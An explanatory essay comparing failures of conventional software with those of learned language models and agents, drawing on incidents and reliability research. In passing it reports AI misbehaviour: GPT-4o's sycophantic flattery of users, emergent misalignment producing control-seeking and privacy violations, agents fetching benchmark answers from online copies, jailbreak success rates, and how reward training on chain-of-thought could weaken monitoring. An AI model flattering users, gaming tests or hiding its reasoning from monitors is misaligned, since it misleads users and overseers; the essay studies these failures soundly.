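# Failures of AI systems compared with conventional software, and the limits of testing with adversarial prompts

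## How conventional software and AI models are built and tested

A payroll program may stop with an error message when an employee record has no tax code. Nobody gets paid that day, and a programmer looks for the line of code that doesn't handle the missing field. A chatbot can fail while seeming to work. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied courteously that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and only later learned the real rule from employees. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

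Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it may have been a hand-written script. But it failed in a way that worries people who build products on learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers that a computer has adjusted using examples. The chatbot did not crash, and its wrong sentence read as well as a correct one would have.

### Faults, failures and oracles

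Software engineers had terms for describing failures long before chatbots, and a simple calculator program can illustrate them. Suppose the program takes two whole numbers of up to nine digits and adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides them. Its specification is a statement of what it must do, precise enough to judge its output by. This specification requires exact products and division that drops the remainder.

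The programmer has reserved 32 binary digits for the result, so it cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647. This is a fault, a defect that can cause a failure under some conditions. A user who multiplies 300 by 40 gets the correct answer, 12,000, but one who multiplies 50,000 by 50,000 gets −1,794,967,296, because the result overflows its space and wraps round into the negative numbers. The second case is a failure, meaning that the system has not delivered the service required of it.

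How often a system fails depends on both its faults and its operational profile, the mix of requests and conditions it meets in actual use. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international qualification for software testers, describes how a person's mistake can introduce a defect and the defect can cause a failure, and notes that some defects never cause one. A corner shop that uses the faulty calculator to multiply prices by quantities could go years without seeing a wrong total.

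A program can also fail while doing exactly what its specification requires. If two friends use this calculator to split a bill of 7 dollars, it gives 3 dollars each, because the specification tells the program to drop the remainder. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) counts such cases as failures because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Testers therefore separate verification, which checks a program against its specification, from validation, which checks it against what its users need.

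An oracle is the procedure that decides whether a program's output is wrong. It can be a rule, a person or another program; for the calculator, a second, trusted calculator would do. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "implicit oracle" for the detection of obvious trouble such as a crash, which is wrong for practically any program. When no full specification exists and no automatic check is adequate, a person has to judge the output, which is slow and expensive. The payroll crash is the first kind of failure, and the refund rule was the second kind until someone compared the chatbot's answer with the webpage.

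Programmers routinely look for faults in several ways. A unit test runs one small piece of a program by itself on an input with a known right answer, such as 6 × 7. Regression tests rerun earlier tests after a change to check that it hasn't broken something that used to work. Fuzzing feeds a program large amounts of random input, usually to see whether it crashes. Miller, Fredriksen and So, in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), used it to crash 25 to 33 per cent of the utility programs on every version of UNIX they tested. Fuzzing is productive, but it depends heavily on the oracle, the means of judging whether a program has behaved correctly. Random nine-digit numbers would make the calculator overflow on almost every multiplication, but a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would report no problem.

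When a test reveals a failure, the programmer reproduces it, finds the defect, fixes it and tests again. In the calculator, the fix is to change one declaration from 32 binary digits to 64. However, the IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* (2024), a handbook of software engineering, warns that engineers cannot always identify a failure's cause with certainty, and that several different modifications may remove the same failure.

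Testing also cannot show that no faults remain, a point the handbook credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The calculator accepts about a billion billion pairs of numbers, and testing multiplication alone on every pair would take about 32 years at a billion tests a second. But the programmer can read the repaired code and work out that the largest possible product fits into 64 binary digits, and this reasoning covers every pair at once.

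### How a language-model product is made

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. To produce an answer, it chooses a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, often hundreds of times. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and building a model is largely a matter of setting them.

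In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model assigns higher probability to the token that comes next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the technical report issued with those models, lists the training data as public material from the internet, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant.

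Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for the models behind ChatGPT. The company first trains the model further on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update to the weights makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the company's published description of how its models should behave.

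Like a calculator's specification, these signals help determine what the system does, but they do so indirectly. A developer chooses what to reward and how much weight to give each signal, then has to find out how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training included an additional signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, but there was no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that kept such behaviour in check.

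The trained model is one component of the product a customer uses. The operator of the service usually places a system prompt, written instructions about the assistant's role and limits, before the user's first message. Many products also retrieve documents, such as a company's refund policy, and insert relevant passages into the text that the model receives. The model may also have access to tools. When its output contains a request in an agreed format, other software runs a search, edits a file or sends a message, and returns the result. A model that acts through tools over many steps is called an agent.

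Most chat products also deliberately draw each next token at random according to the probabilities, rather than always taking the most probable one. This step is known as sampling, and it means the same model can give different answers to the same question. The calculator returns −1,794,967,296 every time, which makes the bug easier to find.

Much of an AI product is ordinary code. Programmers write the sampling routine, the software that carries out tool requests and the code that routes traffic between servers. These parts can contain the same kinds of faults as other conventional software, and unit tests work on them. The model's weights, however, are learned through training. The system prompt falls in between, since people write it in plain language but its effect depends on the weights. Retrieval systems and safety filters often contain a learned model inside a conventional program.

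The output a user sees depends on the model's weights and on other parts of the system, such as the system prompt and safeguards, so a test result applies to the configuration tested. Anthropic released one set of weights as two products: Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. The company also found that safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, with the weights unchanged. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) counts weights, system prompts, sampling settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing as part of the system being assessed, and warns that changing this configuration can make earlier evidence less relevant.

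### Checks before release

Developers run several kinds of checks before releasing a model. OpenAI described a fairly typical set in 2025, although the details differ between companies and have changed since.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, for instance in mathematics or programming, with a scoring rule. Developers use the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Safety evaluations measure how the model responds to dangerous or delicate requests. For the most capable models, they also test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In red-teaming, people inside or outside the company look for flaws by acting as opponents or as users determined to misuse the model. Expert trials are less formal. Experienced staff use the model and judge whether it behaves sensibly, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, developers give the new version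 to a small share of users and compare their ratings and habits with those of users who still have the old one.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers seven areas: catastrophic risks under the company's scaling policy, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment (roughly, whether the model pursues what its developers intend), the model's welfare, and capabilities. Most conventional software is tested in far fewer areas. Outside evaluators also tested versions of the model.

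OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update before releasing it. Benchmark-style evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive evaluation and A/B test results. It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap before restoring the earlier version. OpenAI later said that launching the update had been the wrong decision and committed to treating problems with general behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

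In the same account, OpenAI wrote that the safety evaluations that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company also had evaluations for made-up facts and deception, but had used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

### Reliability, safety and security

That emphasis is easier to assess if we distinguish three properties. Reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure over a stated amount of use under stated conditions. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, while Zhao defines it as freedom from intolerable harm. Security is protection against threats, including deliberate attacks. It covers the confidentiality of data, protection from unauthorised changes, and the system's availability to authorised users.

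Zhao's running example is a customer-support assistant that reads an account summary and policy documents and answers billing questions, but cannot change anything in the account. Suppose an electricity company runs it. If the assistant gets the due date wrong in one answer out of twenty, and customers notice and ask again, the service is unreliable, but no one is harmed and no data leaks. Suppose instead that 9,999 answers in 10,000 are right, but the other one tells a customer who depends on a breathing machine at home that an overdue bill can wait, and the company then cuts the power. Most people would call that assistant reliable but not safe. If every ordinary customer gets a correct answer, but an attacker can use a carefully worded request to obtain a stranger's account summary, the assistant is reliable in ordinary use but insecure.

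The properties interact. As Zhao points out, a security breach can interrupt the service and cause harm. The boundaries between them also depend partly on the specification. For example, an assistant that passed every question to a human would do little damage, but its reliability would depend on whether its owner counted a handover as acceptable service.

The refund advice Moffatt received was a reliability failure that involved no attacker. In 2025, the checks that could stop a release at OpenAI focused mostly on attackers. This raises two questions. The first is how far the failures of learned models differ in kind from those of a payroll program or a calculator, or whether they are familiar failures for which a good oracle is harder to find. The second is whether tests built on adversarial prompts, which are inputs that someone writes or searches for to make a model misbehave, find the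 failures that matter.

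## Why a fault in a learned model has no single location

The calculator's overflow and GPT-4o's flattery are both software failures, but they have little else in common. Five questions bring out the differences.

| | The calculator's overflow | GPT-4o's flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a full specification? | Yes: exact products of whole numbers | Published guidelines discouraged flattery but gave no precise test for it |
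| Can anyone locate the fault? | Yes, in one declaration | OpenAI suspected several training changes acting together |
| Does a repair stay local? | Yes, the other operations work as before | OpenAI withdrew the whole update |
| Does the failure announce itself? | No, the wrong total looks like any other number | No, trial users seemed to like the model |
| Does the same input reproduce it? | Every time | Not reliably, because the model samples its answers |

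A calculator is too simple to represent all conventional software. Large conventional systems, such as a bank's payment network, have most of the traits in the right-hand column to some degree, so the comparison has to include them too.

### What the system was supposed to do

Developers use learned models largely where they can't write a full specification. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argued that machine learning is needed in exactly those cases where software logic alone cannot effectively express the desired behaviour. For example, nobody has written down a rule for producing a tactful reply, so developers supply examples and rewards instead.

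Specifications for conventional systems have gaps as well. The requirements for an airline's booking system may not cover a passenger who changes her name halfway through a purchase. But a programmer has to decide what happens then, and a colleague can read that decision in the code. In a learned model, training fills the gaps, and two training runs can fill them differently.

Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area by one weight, multiplying its number of rooms by another, and adding the results. In the training data, every room measures 20 square metres and every flat costs €60,000 per room. Weights of €3,000 per square metre and zero per room fit these data perfectly, but so do weights of zero per square metre and €60,000 per room, or €1,500 per square metre and €30,000 per room. The three models predict the same price for any flat with 20-square-metre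 rooms, so testing them on such flats can't distinguish them. But for a one-room loft of 100 square metres, they predict €300,000, €60,000 and €180,000 respectively.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that were kept out of training. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On the standard test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ten models for detecting diabetic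 eye disease also diverged more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data.

Those models are old and small by today's standards, but the effect has since appeared in language models. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts got past a model's safety training. The rates correlated at 0.984 between models built on the same pretraining run, but at only 0.811 between models whose pretraining used the same data with a different seed. The largest models in the study had a billion weights, so the size of the effect is uncertain in leading commercial models, which have far more.

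### Finding the fault

Locating a fault in conventional software can be hard too. *Bug-Report-Driven Fault Localization*, a study at the robot maker ABB Robotics, describes it as slow work that requires expertise and often relies on incomplete information. Some faults don't belong to any one component. For example, a hundred servers might each resend a request up to three times if a shared database doesn't respond. That rule is sensible for one server, but if the database slows down for a few seconds, the repeated requests can quadruple its load and keep it slow, even though every server is following its instructions.

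When a rule in conventional software overloads a database, engineers can read the rule and calculate why. Many other faults also have a definite location. *Bug-Report-Driven Fault Localization* (2026) matched old bug reports to the components where ABB's engineers had confirmed the faults. It is hard to imagine matching bug reports to the weights of a language model in the same way. Work on locating faults in deep learning often examines the program that trains the model instead. The faults in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) include a wrong learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and a wrong batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update.

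Research on emergent misalignment tests more directly whether a misbehaviour has a location inside the model. Emergent misalignment occurs when extra training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training models on insecure code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone does not explain what the models learned. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later analyses suggest coherent shifts in the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than isolated errors.

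*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* comes closer to finding a location. In one open model with 14 billion weights, the researchers found a small set of patterns common to misbehaviour in four unrelated subjects. Blocking these patterns during the extra training prevented the broad misbehaviour, and adding them to the untouched model produced it. But editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition to misbehave.

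This is one model, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for the spread as contested. It also reports that the result depends on the training material: models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice give harmful recommendations. Researchers can sometimes trace the cause of a fault, even inside the model, so "no single location" is too strong if it means that nobody can. But they usually can't find a defect that they can remove without changing anything else.

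### Whether a repair stays local

Sculley and colleagues call the reason entanglement. A learned model mixes its inputs together, so nobody can change how it treats one input without affecting how it treats the others. In the example of the flats, suppose the agency that supplies the data starts counting the kitchen as a room. The model with weights of €1,500 per square metre and €30,000 per room now overprices every flat by €30,000. If the developer retrains it on the new data, the only weights that fit are €3,000 per square metre and nothing per room, so the change in counting rooms doubles the weight on floor area.

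The paper summarizes its point as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a principle that also covers training settings and data selection. Its examples were the prediction systems of 2015, whose inputs engineers had usually chosen and labelled. A language model's weights have no such labels, so it is harder to tell what a change has affected.

More recent work has tried to make small repairs on purpose. In knowledge editing, researchers alter a language model's behaviour on a chosen fact, often by changing some of its weights. They have traditionally checked whether the edit works on the original prompt, whether it holds for paraphrases, and whether unrelated answers stay the same, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). A repair can be too narrow as well as too broad. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several well-known methods of editing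 weights did well on the single fact but averaged below 50 per cent on tests of its consequences. For example, a model edited to say that a company has moved from Paris to Rome might still place it in France. Success can also fall when people ask natural questions or when researchers make several edits in a row.

Changes to conventional software can have ruinous side effects too. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost 465 million dollars in 45 minutes, apparently because of unexpected behaviour in obsolete experimental code. Programmers reduce this risk by dividing a program into modules that interact only through defined connections and by running regression tests after each change. Someone who edits the tax module of a payroll program can check what it shares with the module that prints addresses. A language model uses largely the same weights to answer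 tax questions and draft condolence letters, so its developer can run regression tests but has no comparable separation between tasks.

### Noticing and reproducing the failure

The oracle problem is older than language models. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker discussed programs for which no oracle exists, or for which judging the output is too difficult in practice. Some of these programs, such as one that computes a new scientific result, are written because nobody knows the answer. A tester can independently write a second program and compare the outputs, but both programs may contain the same mistake.

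Faults in ordinary code can be hard to notice. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crashes from silent bugs in the libraries that developers use to build learned models. It argues that no universal check can catch all the silent bugs, because the correct result depends on the function, the input and the context. *BuggyMLE* (2026) tested AI agents on repairing machine-learning programs with deliberately inserted bugs. One bug shifted the labels by one place, and the program still printed a validation score of 0.953, although its score on the final test fell to 0.017. Every model in the study repaired silent bugs less often than bugs that lowered the printed score.

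So learned models and other software can both fail silently. The remaining difference is that the implicit oracle, the check for crashes and other obvious trouble, catches very little in a learned model. When a payroll program goes wrong, it often hits a missing field or an impossible date, and its programmer can add more checks of that kind. Such checks are less useful for a language model because almost any sequence of words is a permissible output, and training favours plausible ones.

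*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) shows the result in five models' answers to factual questions. The models answered 98.3 per cent of the fully specified questions, and 39.1 per cent of those answers were wrong. The error rate on everyday questions could be quite different. When the researchers removed the person or thing a question was about, the models asked for clarification only about a third of the time, and 52 per cent of the answers they gave were wrong.

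Asking a model several times and looking for disagreement reveals missing information only some of the time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined coding models given tasks that were underspecified in the everyday sense, meaning that their descriptions were incomplete. On average, inconsistency between a model's attempts rose to 2.79 times its level on the original descriptions. But on a large fraction of the tasks, all the attempts followed the same interpretation, even when there were 25, so comparing them gave no sign that information was missing.

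Reproducibility is the weakest of the five contrasts, because both language models and conventional programs can behave differently from one run to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions to refuse or comply flipped between runs at a rate of 19.4 per cent under ordinary random sampling, and 7.8 per cent with the randomness setting at zero. A conventional program can vary because of a timing bug. Suppose a ticket website checks that a seat is free and then marks it as sold. If two buyers click within the same few milliseconds, both checks can succeed before either sale goes through. A tester may try the same purchase a thousand times without triggering the bug.

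The variation in the ticket website, though, comes from the fault, and a correct repair ends it. Developers of language models introduce variation deliberately, so they learn little from one good answer, and after a repair they can often show only that the failure has become rarer.

### Flattery and a routing error

The GPT-4o update combined candidate improvements in the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then merges them into one model. This is reasonable if the changes don't interact much, but by the company's early assessment, these did. Users' thumbs-up ratings probably added to the model's flattery, since people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The memory feature made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

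The company's published guidelines, the Model Spec, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. But the instructions for hands-on testing didn't cover it, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. Research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI had a sentence describing the failure but, apart from a few testers' unease, no test oracle to detect it. The full rollback took about 24 hours. Because it restored the previous model, it presumably removed the update's useful changes along with the flattery.

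Four months later, users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining that the models' answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, traces the decline to three faults in the software and configuration around the models.

The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests from 5 August, until a routine change in how the company balanced traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected more than others. The second fault, a misconfiguration, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer. Someone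 who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply.

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. To choose the next token, the software first finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. For certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on what other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were switched on.

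To users, all this looked like a model that had become less capable, so they could not tell from the symptoms whether the fault was in the code or in what the model had learned. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The distinction between the serving software and the learned model holds up better when we ask what each was supposed to do. The serving software has an exact job, which is to compute the probabilities that the weights determine and sample from them correctly. For the compiler bug, Anthropic's engineers had a reference for correct behavior because the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, whereas OpenAI had no equivalent reference for the right amount of praise. Anthropic could correct the routing, undo the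 misconfiguration and switch to an exact method of finding the top tokens, all without retraining a model. But its engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, and rolled back the change there as a precaution.

### Cases that cross the line

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI system into data, model, computing infrastructure, code and people, each with its own ways of failing. Later postmortems describe faults in several of these parts at once. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation by the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after complaints about declining quality. The team found no single large cause and blamed a combination of shifts in behaviour over time and smaller problems, including a sampling bug that made the model change languages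 mid-sentence in under 0.25 per cent of sessions.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again traces what looked like a general decline in quality to three changes. One was a deliberate trade-off in which the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. It reversed the decision when users objected.

The first was a conventional bug. To save computation, the software was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause. But the bug was visible in the code, and the company's Opus 4.7 model found it when later given the relevant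 files to review.

The second was a new instruction in the system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic then removed lines of the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found a 3 per cent drop on one of them. This fault had a location, and deleting the instruction was a simple repair. But a careful reader could hardly have known from the instruction that it would make the agent worse at programming, so Anthropic had to find out by experiment.

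A learned habit can have a traceable cause too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models had begun putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company connected the habit to a reward meant for "Nerdy", an optional playful personality that accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it examined, that reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

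OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without them. According to the company, the habit transferred during training, and model-written answers containing it then entered the data for later training. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company also had to suppress the mentions with an instruction in Codex.

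An ordinary programming error can also have lasting effects if it occurs during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It exposed about 8 per cent of the models' written reasoning to the system that calculated their rewards, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A model rewarded in this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model. A programmer can correct the code that caused the error, but this doesn't undo whatever the models have already learned.

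## Inconsistent answers and failures over a conversation

Suppose five passengers in identical circumstances send the same refund request to an airline's AI customer-service agent, which approves three and refuses two. A test that tries each task once would record a success or a failure by chance, without showing that the next passenger might get the opposite decision. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to argue that the accuracy figure from a single run, which most agent benchmarks report, leaves out much of what an operator needs to know.

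They propose twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under identical conditions. Robustness is whether it stays accurate when the wording changes, a tool fails or data arrive in a different format. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its results. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks the rules of its job and how much harm results. The metrics don't cover deliberate attacks.

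Rabanser and colleagues call this whole profile "reliability", which is broader than the classical definition, the probability of service without failure. A score of 0.87 on their scale therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an 87 per cent chance of success. They argue that the classical definition assumes a clear notion of failure, a known operational profile and stated operating conditions, and that none of these is settled for agents. Zhao sees the same difficulties but treats them as modelling problems and keeps the classical meaning.

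### Repeating the same task

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and notes the share of successes, *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

Two agents that are both 50 per cent accurate can be at opposite ends of this scale. If the first agent succeeds half the time on every task, each task scores (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0, so the agent's consistency is 0. If the second always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, each task scores either (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 or (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so the agent's consistency is 1.

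The second agent's operator can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person, but the first agent's operator cannot. If answers are easy to check, though, the first agent's operator can retry failed tasks, and the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 99.6 per cent. Retrying does not help the second agent. Inconsistency therefore matters most where answers are hard to check or where a wrong action, such as a refund, takes effect immediately.

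A high success rate per run can also mislead. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task, in independent runs, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. An agent that always fails on one task in ten and always succeeds on the others has the same overall success rate, but a 90 per cent chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row.

The preprint used a version of the formula with a statistical error, which gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, even a task with only one failure. Outside readers noticed the error and the final paper corrects it, so the preprint's consistency scores of 30 to 75 per cent are out of date. The corrected formula describes only the runs that the testers observed. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on each run would score about 0.2 on average, because some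 sets of five would by chance contain many more successes than failures, or the reverse.

### Results for 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions for a general assistant require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong reference answers, so the team used only the remaining 26. The team ran each task five times. It set the sampling randomness to zero for models that allow this, which probably makes the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

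Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores for the 15 agents. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest agent score on each measure, averaged over both benchmarks.

| Measure | What it compares | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tasks solved | 16.7% to 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | Success or failure across repeated runs | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Consistency of action types | Kinds of action chosen across runs | 0.77 to 0.90 |
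| Consistency of action order | Sequence of actions across runs | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, relative to normal | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy on reworded tasks, relative to normal | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Discrimination | Confidence in successes against failures (0.5 is guesswork) | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 to 0.99 |
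| Overall reliability | Average of consistency, predictability and robustness | 0.69 to 0.87 |

When a task is run five times, its outcome-consistency score is 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The most consistent agent scored 0.87 overall, so it had mixed results on roughly 14 to 20 per cent of tasks. The least consistent scored 0.55, so it had mixed results on roughly 47 to 70 per cent.

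Consistency isn't good in itself. The least accurate agent solved only 16.7 per cent of the tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time. The formula also favours agents with very high or very low accuracy, because an agent with accuracy *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80 per cent accuracy and 0.44 at 16.7 per cent, but zero at 50 per cent. The agent with the lowest score in the table had 50.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from capability, but the corrected formula only partly does this.

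Rabanser and colleagues found that all 15 agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. For example, a coding agent might read files, edit them and run tests every time it adds a feature, but write the tests first on some runs and last on others. This can be harmless, though it makes the agent's work harder to audit. The researchers also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

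To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after a task how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their confidence is closer to their average success rate. But an agent that solves 70 per cent of its tasks and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its ratings give users no way to tell which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. The most accurate agent in Princeton's table scored 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On GAIA, discrimination has mostly stagnated or got worse in newer models.

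Compliance has improved. In the latest version of the customer-service test, serious violations were rare among the leading models, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-4o, an older model, judged from transcripts whether an agent had broken a rule, so these scores depend on its accuracy.

The main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in the final version, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

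The overall score is the weakest support for this finding. According to an outside review of the preprint on PREreview, equal weights suit no particular use, since a bank would care far more about broken rules than about uneven computing costs. The review also raises the concerns that correlated metrics may count the same property twice, and that self-reported confidence and a model acting as judge are both questionable measures. The researchers accept several of these points. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

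The two trends are also hard to compare because part of the "reliability" score rises automatically when overconfident agents become more accurate. The predictability score is one minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so an agent that always reports 100 per cent confidence gets a predictability score exactly equal to its accuracy. Predictability accounts for most of the gap between the most and least reliable agents, which differ by 0.41 in predictability but only 0.10 in consistency and 0.02 in robustness. Robustness is already so close to its maximum that it can hardly rise. The scores for outcome consistency and discrimination are better evidence that agents still need to improve in something besides accuracy.

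In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that better models could eventually remove the problem, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. They estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They also point out that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in failures will be about as hard as the last, but they list it as one way they could be wrong.

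The test itself needed repairs because, while preparing the final version, the team found three ways agents could get the answers to GAIA. A file in the agent's working folder contained the correct answer, some folder names identified the benchmark, and copies of the answers were available online. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to one of the online copies. Scoring only the final answer would have counted these cases as successes.

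### Changing the wording

People rarely phrase a request exactly as a tester did. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that even formatting changes that kept a prompt's meaning, such as different separators or spacing, could change the accuracy of one version of Llama 2 by up to 76 percentage points.

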